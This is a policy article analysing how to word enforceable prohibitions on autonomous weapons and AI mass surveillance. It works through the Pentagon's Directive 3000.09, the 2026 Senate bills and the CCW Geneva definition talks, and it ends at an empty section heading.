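# Writing enforceable limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance

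## What a prohibition needs before it can be enforced

Governments, international bodies and AI companies have tried to place two limits on the use of artificial intelligence, summed up as "no autonomous weapons, no mass surveillance". An autonomous weapon usually means one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human action. Mass surveillance has no comparably settled meaning, though most people who use the phrase mean watching whole populations rather than particular suspects. Each limit is a red line, meaning that a company, state or treaty forbids that use of AI whatever the benefit. The wording of these limits became urgent in 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disagreed over keeping both in a military contract.

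Two reasonable people can accept a ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and still disagree about what violates it. In September 2026, Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* on a Swedish drone that did what the title describes, but with the help of a map that people had drawn. One reader will call the drone an autonomous weapon, citing Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), which defines such weapons as those that select and engage targets from sensor processing rather than human inputs. Another will answer that the map was an important human input. Similarly, if an agency buys the phone locations of everyone in a city, one person will see mass surveillance and another will see a lawful purchase of data that any advertiser could have bought.

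Both have read the wording correctly, but they are dealing with boundary cases, which are uses on which the wording gives no clear answer. A loophole, by contrast, is a use that the drafters meant to stop but their wording permits. Both problems can be fixed with a specification, which is a prohibition written so that two independent reviewers with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict.

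### Seven uses close to the line

Four weapons and three kinds of surveillance, labelled W1 to W4 and S1 to S3, make good tests for any proposed wording.

W1 is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles automatically. The American Phalanx gun has been at sea since 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets on its own, and assesses whether it has destroyed them.

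W2 is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles until it finds a target. It searches for radar signals. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells such a weapon, called Harpy, which its brochure *HARPY* (2025) advertises as "fully autonomous". According to IAI's website, the crew can launch Harpy without knowing where the enemy radar is.

W3 is a small drone that a pilot points at a vehicle and that steers itself after losing its radio link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* describes how the pilot clicks on an object on the screen and the drone keeps heading for it when jamming cuts the connection. This kind of self-guidance raised Ukrainian drones' success rate from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

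W4 is software that proposes targets that an officer approves within seconds. It is one type of what militaries call a decision-support system. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that in the US military's Maven Smart System, AI models mark possible targets in live video, and a user can pick one, compare the available weapons and order the strike from the same screen. In testimony to +972 Magazine, quoted on a Utrecht University blog, an Israeli intelligence officer described spending 20 seconds on each target from a system called Lavender.

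S1 is a language model that builds profiles of citizens from purchased phone-location data. Phone apps and advertising networks collect the locations, and brokers sell them to anyone who pays, including government agencies. A few weeks of these records are enough for a model to infer where a person sleeps, works and worships.

S2 is face search over stored video. The software turns every face in the footage into a string of numbers and compares it with the numbers for a photograph. Police can run the search years after the footage was recorded, on people nobody suspected of anything when they were filmed.

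S3 is the sorting of foreign intercepts that contain citizens' calls. When an agency intercepts a foreigner's call with a citizen, it records the citizen too. Software can transcribe, translate and rank the recordings, and the ranking determines which ones an analyst hears.

### In, on or out of the loop

The most common way to sort the weapons is by the position of the human. DiNapoli (2026) defines the three usual terms in *The End of the Loop*. With a human in the loop, the weapon applies force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person oversees it. With a human out of the loop, no person takes part. By these definitions, the human seems to be in the loop for W4, on the loop for W1 (the crew can switch the gun off) and out of the loop for W2.

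A rule that requires a human in the loop has to define where the loop begins and ends. *Principles into Practice*, a text on military ethics, gives the example of AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a hostile aircraft on radar and fires. The missile then flies to the expected area, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft again and works out the interception. The text concludes that a human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance. A sentry gun that fires at anything moving in its area raises a similar problem. Its commander can turn it off, which looks like oversight, but once it is running it selects and engages targets without him. Reitinger's encyclopedia entry, *Warfare*, treats the difference between being on the loop and out of it as one of degree.

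The terms also don't specify how much thinking the human does, so the officer with 20 seconds counts as in the loop. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who worries that approval could become a formality because people rely on what the machine tells them. The facts about Lavender are also in dispute. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites two Israeli academics who maintain that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine the recommendations afterwards. Without a record of who approved what, and when, an outsider cannot tell which account is right.

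### What the wording has to fix

"A human must be in the loop" is therefore not yet a specification. To become one, a prohibition has to settle seven points.

1. Whom it binds. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone operating entirely under AI control killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, after aiming at propane tanks at a gas station and hitting a wall, as Yildirim (2026), in *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians*, recounts. It ran on an Nvidia minicomputer which is not for sale in Russia but which resellers can supply, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*. A limit on the manufacturer alone does not reach the army that fires the drone.

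2. Which system. In Maven, computer-vision models find the objects, software from the company Palantir displays them, and a language model helps analysts to question the results. If a clause forbids "AI that selects targets", each supplier can reply that the selecting happens in somebody else's part.

3. Which act. A ban on machines *selecting* targets leaves W3 alone, because the pilot clicked on the vehicle. A ban on machines *engaging* targets without further human action might catch it. In the same way, a ban on "collecting" location data may not touch an agency that buys it (S1).

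4. What threshold. Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, using phone records and other data, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets, according to Meyer (2024), in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*. A drafter who writes "mass" has to decide whether to count the people scored or the people listed, and how many are too many.

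5. Which exceptions. Almost everyone would exempt W1, since no sailor can react fast enough to an incoming missile. But the current Phalanx can also fire at helicopters and small boats, as the U.S. Navy notes, and those have people in them. An exception for "ship defence guns" lets in more than one for "guns firing at incoming missiles".

6. What evidence counts. In the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, Ukrainian investigators found object-recognition code that they could still read, as Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reports. That was luck. Ukrainian developers encrypt their own drones' software so that nobody can reverse-engineer it, according to CSIS, and an inspector who counts on wreckage will often find nothing legible. A clause that obliges the operator to keep logs does not depend on luck.

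7. Who decides, and with what consequence. More than 50 countries had signed a US-led declaration on the military use of AI by April 2024, which calls for such use to comply with international law. As Meyer points out, it is nonbinding. A signatory that breaks it faces criticism and no penalty.

The kind of document largely settles the first and last of these points. A usage policy sets a company's conditions for its customers. The company can change it alone, is the first to interpret it, and enforces it mainly by cutting off access. A contract binds only those who sign it, but neither side can rewrite it alone, and either can in principle take a breach to court. A statute applies to everyone in its jurisdiction, including companies that never agreed to it, and can carry fines or prison. If a contract contains an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a product for everything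 the law allows, the vendor's own limits no longer apply, and any use that the statutes don't address is unrestricted.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules, such as "no faster than 100 kilometres an hour", and standards, such as "no faster than is reasonable". According to *Rules Versus Standards*, an economic analysis by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), the difference is that lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas a judge or official gives a standard its content afterwards. The distinction doesn't depend on length or detail, since a rule can be as short as a speed limit or run to many pages.

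Timing determines who pays. Rules cost more to write, because somebody has to work out the answers in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because everyone who has to obey one, and every judge who has to enforce it, must work out the answer again. The frequency of cases then decides which is cheaper. Suppose a rule costs *D* more than a standard to write and saves *s* each time someone applies it. After *n* applications the rule is the cheaper of the two if

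*n* × *s* > *D*.

In an invented example, a rule that takes 1,000 extra hours to draft and saves half an hour per decision makes up the drafting time after 2,000 decisions. Klare cites a White House count that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days in the war on Iran, or over 340 a day. At that rate, the rule would have made up the time within a week. Software that sifts phone records would reach 2,000 decisions even sooner. For an event that happens once in a decade, a standard is probably the better choice.

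Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with a command when they can easily find out what it requires. An officer with 20 seconds can check a target against a list but can hardly judge what is reasonable.

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, consists largely of standards. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters, to refrain from attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and to take precautions. These duties apply to W1 through W4 however autonomous the weapon is. They do not govern S1 to S3 in peacetime, when domestic law and human rights law apply. Standards can be interpreted loosely, as the word "excessive" shows. Meyer reports that the Israeli military stated in 2024 that it does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive, and that +972's sources said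 it had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 bystanders for a single junior Hamas operative. An army could consistently make that statement and follow that practice if it decided for itself what "excessive" meant.

On 28 February 2026, a US strike on a primary school in Minab killed more than 170 people. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps had not recorded the building's conversion to civilian use, and that the site had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials blamed human error rather than the technology. "Adequate" is a standard, and here the supervision was judged against it after the strike. Under a rule that no site may go on the list unless an officer has checked its use within, say, the past 90 days, staff would have known beforehand what to do, and investigators could have checked whether they had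 done it.

### The case for vagueness

Drafters often leave words open on purpose, for reasons besides laziness or bad faith. The UN talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, so a phrase that each state can read in its own way may be the only one they can all accept. Technology also changes quickly. In March 2025 CSIS wrote that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield" in Ukraine, and the deaths in Zaporizhzhia came sixteen months later. A rule written for the drones of early 2025 might have become outdated. Finally, an exact rule shows people how to follow its wording while defeating its purpose. If the rule demands 30 seconds of review per target, some units will install a 30-second timer and go on approving everything. A duty of "genuine" review at least leaves them exposed to a later finding that their review was a sham.

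The argument from agreement is partly right, because a shared phrase gives later negotiators something to build on and critics something to quote. But the parties have agreed only on the phrase. They still disagree about the Swedish drone, and that disagreement will become apparent when somebody fires one. The argument from technology is strong against rules that name components or models, but much weaker against rules that name functions. For example, "selects and engages targets without further human action" describes a naval gun from 1980 and a drone from 2026 equally well.

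Vague wording makes a rule easier to evade, because an organisation only has to change its interpretation. To evade an exact rule, it has to change what it does, which leaves traces, and the drafters can then close the gap. Drafters can also combine an exact rule with a general ban on arrangements designed to defeat it, which would deal with the 30-second timer.

Vague wording is tolerable in ordinary law because courts eventually settle what it means. "Negligence" means something to a driver or a surgeon because courts have decided many cases and published their reasons. Targeting and intelligence work mostly lack such rulings because the evidence is secret, the people affected rarely learn enough to sue, and the organisation that uses the system is usually the one that interprets the words. Under those conditions, a vague standard may never acquire any definite meaning. The case for open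 wording is therefore good only where an independent body will see the evidence and rule on it, and most of the seven uses currently have no such body.

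## The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the US military's policy on autonomous weapons. It replaced a version from November 2012. A directive is an order from the department's leaders to its own staff. It binds nobody else, and the leaders can change it without asking Congress. Several bills in Congress nevertheless copy Directive 3000.09's definition of an autonomous weapon, and OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon refers to the directive.

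### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. By its definition, a weapon system is autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it "can select and engage targets" and needs nothing more from "an operator". The 2012 wording was "a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) when that version came out. Removing "human" changes little, because the glossary still defines an operator as a person.

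An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can do the same things, but its operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Within that limit, its software may find and track possible targets, show them to the operator, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the munition to its target.

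A "specific target group" means a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks. A type of target, such as one model of tank, does not count, so an officer cannot "select" every tank of that model in a province and call the weapon semi-autonomous. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes one hypothetical boundary case, in which a drone swarm is sent against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time it arrives. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

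One machine can also meet the definitions of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, because the first covers weapons that *can* select targets and the second covers weapons *intended* to attack only what an operator selected. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack by itself. According to a 2023 interview with the chief executive of its maker, Anduril, the operator still makes the final decision to strike. Under the review procedure, a weapon counts as semi-autonomous if the department intends no autonomous mode for it, whatever its software could do. Commanders need fresh approval to use it in another way, but nothing in the machine has to enforce that rule.

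### No banned weapons

Many people, including some in the military, have mistaken the directive for a ban. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones at the Pentagon, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* responded, "He is simply wrong." When the revised directive came out, Michael Horowitz, who directed the responsible Pentagon office, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He wanted the new language to give people inside and outside the Pentagon a common understanding of the policy.

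Breaking Defense reported that the revised directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and added a flow chart and a working group, but no major new limits on development. Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the 2012 original, explained the new version in an annotated copy for the think tank CNAS, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems.

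Confusion about the directive has continued since it was rewritten. Just Security says a "natural reading" of it is that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons. That reading is hard to reconcile with the text, which allows the department to field any such weapon once three senior officials approve it.

The directive does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles, among other things. Early research is also largely free of senior review. The first review comes before "formal development", which for most programmes begins only after engineers have matured the technology and passed a preliminary design review. The second comes before "fielding", which excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A team could therefore build a prototype that picks its own targets and fire it on a range before any of the senior officials had to review it, although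 the directive's general duties on design and testing would still apply.

### The flow chart and the signatures

The flow chart consists of four questions about a proposed weapon.

1. Has a senior review already approved this system, or one not substantially different, or does the department intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and fires only at materiel (roughly, equipment)?
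3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that fires only at materiel in order to defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel, for example by jamming electronics?

If any answer is yes, the weapon follows the ordinary rules for buying military equipment. If all four are no, it needs senior review. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The weapon needs a second round of approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research and engineering. If they refuse, the chart ends with the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

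Before development, the directive requires these officials to verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or request further input. They also check that the design accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target, that the service has planned realistic tests, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review. Before fielding, they look at the test results. Operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off, and engineers must be able to reprogram the system quickly if it misbehaves.

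Any of the four officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause contains no time limit, no test beyond the word "urgent" and no duty to inform Congress. It lifts only the senior review, so the separate legal review and the duty to design for human judgment remain.

A more ordinary way to avoid the review is to answer yes to one of the four questions. The military services submit weapons for review, so they make the first judgment about whether a weapon needs one, and the working group advises on it only when a service asks. The directive calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt. An auditor with access could check those records, but the directive does not provide for one from outside the department.

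### Four weapons on the chart

W1, the Phalanx ship's gun, is autonomous, but the answer to question 2 is yes. The crew can stop it, and it defends a crewed ship against missiles that arrive within seconds, so a new gun of this kind would need no senior review. It is less clear whether the same is true when the gun is used against small boats and helicopters. The directive leaves the meaning of "materiel" to a separate military dictionary and does not address whether a boat with people in it counts only as equipment.

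W2, the Harpy, is the only one of the four that clearly needs senior review. Its crew can launch it against enemy radars in general without selecting a particular one, and none of the defensive exemptions applies. A US service would need three approvals before developing such a weapon and three more before fielding it. But if the service intended the same munition only for radars that the crew had already located, it could classify the munition as a semi-autonomous "fire and forget" weapon. The service would then rely on the crew's procedures to make it likely that the seeker found only the chosen radar.

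W3, the drone that keeps heading for the vehicle its pilot clicked on, is semi-autonomous because the glossary expressly allows guidance towards a selected target, so it needs no senior review. This would change if the service intended the drone to look for another vehicle after losing the first.

W4, the targeting software, may not be a weapon system, in which case the directive does not apply to it. If it counts as part of one, it is semi-autonomous, because it shows possible targets to an officer who chooses among them. Either way, it does not need senior review, even though the officer spends only 20 seconds on each target. This gap is large because strikes that depend on such software far outnumber Harpy strikes. Just Security also warns that autonomy may come to lie in the network that plans an attack, while the rules cover individual weapons.

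### What "appropriate" means

Two reviewers with the chart would probably agree on most of these answers, but the directive would give them much less help in deciding whether a weapon that reaches the senior review should pass. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate" or "human judgment", though it does define "failure", "operating state" and "state transition matrix".

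The omission is deliberate. In a 2016 statement that Just Security cites, the US mission to the United Nations explained that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's function, where it operates, how it might fail and how much time is available. A person could approve each shot from a drone that searches a town for several hours, but not from a gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

This is a good argument against a single level for all weapons, but a weaker one against setting levels for different situations, which the department has already done in its exemptions. Under questions 2 and 3, supervision is in effect enough when the targets are materiel and the purpose is defence. The drafters could have added similar entries for loitering weapons, with a maximum search time, a maximum area and a list of permitted targets. A general standard could have covered the cases that did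 not fit.

The phrase also leaves room for dispute about *when* people must exercise judgment. Lushenko, one of the experts Small Wars Journal (2026) interviewed, points to the argument that designers can build the checks into the weapon. If an engineer's choices two years before the attack count as human judgment over the use of force, almost any weapon could satisfy the requirement. Another expert, Tsotniashvili, said, "Ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." Rival phrases that diplomats debate in Geneva, such as "meaningful human control", can also be criticized as ambiguous.

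The directive sets out a strong review procedure but does not define "appropriate", the standard that reviewers must apply. It specifies which officials decide, when they must decide and what they must consider. This probably restrains programme managers, who have to persuade three senior people with different interests. But all three work for the same department, and the directive does not require them to publish what they approve. No weapon is publicly known to have passed the review. According to Just Security, there are no reports that the US has deployed an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and the department has not directly stated that it hasn't. Outsiders therefore cannot learn what "appropriate" means from past decisions.

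### The 2026 review and a new command

In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum meant to "responsibly accelerate" the use of AI in intelligence and warfare. It ordered the Pentagon to review and update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, Just Security reports. The memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" but does not specify who should provide it, Small Wars Journal notes. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the update would increase the risk to civilians, and asked how it would protect US troops from autonomous weapons.

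The 90 days ended by mid-September. As of early December, the department does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the one to read.

Meanwhile Hegseth has been preparing to buy and use many more such weapons. On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and that the command is to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise a new combatant command, but the Pentagon memo's two signatories wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

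The command would strain the review procedure more than anything publicly known has so far. Three senior officials can carefully examine a handful of weapons a year. But if drone software changes every few weeks, someone must decide each time whether the new version differs "substantially" from the approved one, and a command created for speed will have a reason to decide that it doesn't.

### Congress tries to write limits into law

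Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over Claude helped bring the subject to Congress, where senators introduced several bills between March and June 2026. If enacted, the bills would be harder to change than the directive, which a defense secretary can rewrite alone.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), came first, on 17 March. One of the three uses of AI it would forbid the Department of Defense is launching or detonating a nuclear weapon. Another is lethal force by autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", words that neither the bill nor the directive defines. The bill also requires other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to be consistent with the directive "dated January 25, 2023", so a looser directive issued later would not loosen the statute.

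The third prohibition, on surveillance, is much better drafted. It would bar the department from using AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis", whatever the source of the data. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) from Senator Slotkin's office describes this as a ban on "domestic mass surveillance", but the bill never uses the word "mass". Because the bill requires a legal basis for each person, it doesn't need to define how many people must be monitored before surveillance counts as mass surveillance.

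The bill's wording on the origin of the data covers S1, the profiles built from purchased phone locations, because it no longer matters that the agency bought the data. S2 is harder to judge because a face search for one suspect may have an individual basis, but the software compares the suspect's photograph with everybody in the footage, and the bill does not settle whether those people are being monitored. In S3 the agency has a reason to listen to the foreigner, but it is unclear whether that reason covers the citizen on the other end of the line. The bill also binds only the Department of Defense, which includes the National Security Agency, so a police force could still run all three systems.

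Another sentence forbids using AI "solely" to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects, such as protest. An agency could avoid this ban by naming a second purpose, but it would still need an individual basis.

The defense secretary could waive the ban on autonomous lethal force, but not the other two bans. The waiver lasts up to a year and is renewable. The secretary must sign it personally, certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and notify Congress within five days. The secretary must also certify that the weapon is no more likely to produce a result the commander did not intend than trained human operators doing the same job in the same conditions. This is the closest the weapons part of the bill comes to a specification, because two reviewers could compare the same test results. Oddly, it applies only when the secretary wants to waive the ban. It also measures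 only departures from the commander's intent, so a mistake in the target list, like the one before the Minab school strike, would presumably not count against a weapon that hit its assigned target.

Senator Mark Kelly took a different approach in the U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), introduced on 4 June. The department's director of operational test and evaluation would have to certify any weapon capable of selecting and engaging targets without human supervision before it could be fielded. Independent testers would first have to try to jam and deceive the weapon. This gives the decision to an official who tests weapons rather than buying them. The secretary would report to Congress every six months for six years and keep a central record of incidents, including cases in which a weapon selected a wrong target but did not fire. Recording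 these near misses is useful because they are more common than disasters. The bill exempts weapons, such as W1, that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

Kelly's bill also defines its key phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", as the ability of a commander or operator to understand the context in which the weapon works, to supervise or stop its use of force, and to ensure that it complies with the law. But the ability to supervise or stop the use of force is required only "when appropriate given system design", so the bill would set the weakest requirements for the weapons that are hardest for people to control. For example, a manufacturer could build a loitering weapon without a radio link and then argue that supervision was not appropriate given the design.

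### The Senate committee's text

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill on 10 June. In NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI*, Slotkin had said she expected her bill to go into the base text. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee instead largely followed a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and added substantial portions of Kelly's.

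The resulting bill, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), begins by making it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" with appropriate human oversight. It then defines two "appropriate levels of human judgment", a term the directive leaves undefined. A weapon is at Level 1 if its failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Nearly every lethal weapon would be at Level 2. Because the levels grade only the weapon's danger, an officer would still not know how much judgment to exercise, such as how long to look at a target.

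Other parts of the text are more useful. They cover any "artificial intelligence capability" as well as weapons, so the rules would apply to W4. They require records of target selection data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, detailed enough for a review after an attack. The first review would come before prototyping, earlier than under the directive, and each approval would expire after three years. But the design duties, including the record-keeping, apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and Kelly's phrase about system design appears here too.

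The committee also reduced the number of required approvals. The directive requires three officials to approve a weapon. Under the bill, the under secretary for research and engineering, or someone the secretary designates, would verify it "in consultation with" the vice chairman. A secretary who wanted to move quickly could designate a reviewer who wanted the same.

Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reports that the draft would bar AI from launching nuclear weapons and from applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. The Arms Control Association considers these surveillance protections less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The draft would create an incident repository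 like Kelly's and give the testing director a role in evaluating weapons, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate bill would go further by also banning AI from nuclear targeting. It would exempt semi-autonomous, non-lethal and defensive systems, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, and some arms control advocates warned that workarounds in the bills could make them ineffective. The exemption for defensive systems is an obvious candidate for such a workaround, since armies describe many operations as defensive.

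*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) shows that by mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, while the Senate text under discussion was still the committee's. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging lawmakers to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In early December 2026 Congress was still working on the bill, and none of these provisions was law.

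## The Geneva talks: defining an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's directive and the bills in Congress concern only the United States. The main attempt to find wording that China, Russia, India and Israel can also accept has taken place in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The 1980 treaty has 128 parties and restricts particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols. On 4 September 2026, after twelve years of talks, the parties agreed on a description of autonomous weapons.

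### Twelve years and the consensus rule

States began the talks with informal meetings in 2014. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which started work in 2017, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. Despite its name, the group consists of government delegations. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and campaign groups attend as observers, who can speak but cannot block anything. In 2019 the group produced eleven guiding principles, which state, among other things, that international humanitarian law applies fully to these weapons and that responsibility stays with people, but do not define the weapons.

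In 2023 the parties gave the group three years to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The instrument could be a treaty or something weaker, so states that opposed a treaty could still take part. The group met for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, under the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

Consensus means that any one of the 128 parties can stop a text. On 31 August, in the last week of talks, In den Bosch asked delegations only whether they could live with his wording, not whether they agreed with it, according to an automatic UN transcript that is not an official record (United Nations, 2026). The consensus rule keeps the states that build most of these weapons in the talks. It also encourages vague wording, because one delegation can reject a word as too broad and another can reject the same word as too narrow.

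### Definitions that hardly any weapon met

In April 2018 China submitted a working paper that listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill. It acts without human intervention or control during its entire task, and nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

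If a weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify, none of the four test weapons does. The crew of W1, the Phalanx gun, can switch it off. W2, the Harpy, attacks only radars. A pilot chooses the target for W3, the drone that steers itself after losing its radio link, and an officer approves the targets that W4, the targeting software, proposes. The definition is meant for a ban, but international humanitarian law already forbids weapons with the fourth characteristic, striking regardless of target. A ban on weapons with all five would therefore forbid nothing that armies may lawfully use now.

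The British Ministry of Defence used a different test. Its 2011 doctrine, repeated in 2017, called a system autonomous only if it was "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". A machine that followed its programming, however complicated, was merely automated. By that standard, a weapon could search a province for tanks and destroy them without being autonomous. A House of Lords committee complained in 2018 that the definition was out of step with those of most other governments. The definition is also impossible to apply reliably, since no test shows whether a machine understands an intention or only behaves as if it did. This hardly mattered in 2011, when no weapon even appeared to understand intentions. Language models can now turn a commander's sentence into a plan, so reviewers could disagree about whether a weapon that uses one is autonomous.

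A state that builds weapons has an obvious reason to like such definitions, because they let it support a ban and keep everything it owns. In the same month as its working paper, China announced that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. A better reason for such definitions is that armies have had mines, homing torpedoes and guided missiles for decades, and a definition that covers all of them would turn a discussion of new weapons into one about existing arsenals. China was still making this argument in August 2026, when its delegation warned that one sentence of the draft might cover ordinary missiles, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

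### Three functions

The alternative is to define an autonomous weapon by what it does. The Pentagon's directive had done this since 2012 with the words "select and engage". The Geneva group ended up with three functions: identifying a possible target, selecting it and engaging it. This approach does not depend on how intelligent the machine is, and Chile's delegation pointed out that the machine need not contain any AI.

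The third function narrows the definition, because a weapon has to perform all three. Suppose analysts identify twenty enemy vehicles and a swarm of drones decides which of them to hit. The manufacturer could argue that the swarm falls outside the definition because people did the identifying. Norway had wanted identification to be an alternative to selection, and called accepting the longer list a big concession.

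South Africa proposed narrowing the definition further, to weapons that can "positively" identify a target, because it wanted more certainty about what a weapon would hit. Norway replied that a weapon that can't reliably identify its targets is even more concerning, and that the extra word would exempt it. Norway was right. If drafters put a quality they want weapons to have into the definition, the rules won't cover the worst weapons, which lack that quality, so the rules should require it instead.

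### From "functionally integrated" to "operating together"

In den Bosch revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. The November 2024 draft described an autonomous weapon as an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. In September 2025, 42 states called the May 2025 version a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, more than 70 states supported negotiating on the group's text, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

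The next version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), came out on 18 December. It put "functionally" before "integrated", restored "identify" and dropped a passage that had defined "lethal". Acheson (2026) describes these changes in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*. The draft of 5 June 2026 added an exclusion for weapons whose targets a person had determined, and in July in den Bosch put that draft unchanged into the draft final report. Most of the remaining changes came in the last week.

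| Version | Main sentence | Sub-paragraph A |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | "functionally integrated combination"; "can identify, select, and engage" | A system stays in even if an operator sets the parameters of the target |
| June and July 2026 | "functionally integrated technological components"; "can" | Adds that a system is out if personnel determine the specific target or group of targets |
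| Chair's proposal, 31 August 2026 | "operate together to"; "with lethal force" | Personnel must determine a "specific" group, "and the moment of engagement" |
| Adopted, 4 September 2026 | "operating together"; "is capable of"; "in a way that results in loss of life" | Refers to a "specific group of targets" |

The result is paragraph 25 of the group's report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Its main sentence describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination "is capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target without a human operator intervening, and of doing so "in a way that results in loss of life".

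The first phrase, "functionally integrated", deals with weapons made up of several machines. One drone might carry the camera, a second the computer and a third the warhead. Russia and Mexico wanted the text to cover such weapons, and the phrase was meant to show that the parts need not sit in one casing. Israel objected that it might also cover outside sources of information that a weapon relies on. The United States disliked the phrase too, and Britain said that it had no understood definition. In den Bosch then replaced it with "operate together", which he thought meant the same and was harder to misunderstand.

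### From "can" to "is capable of"

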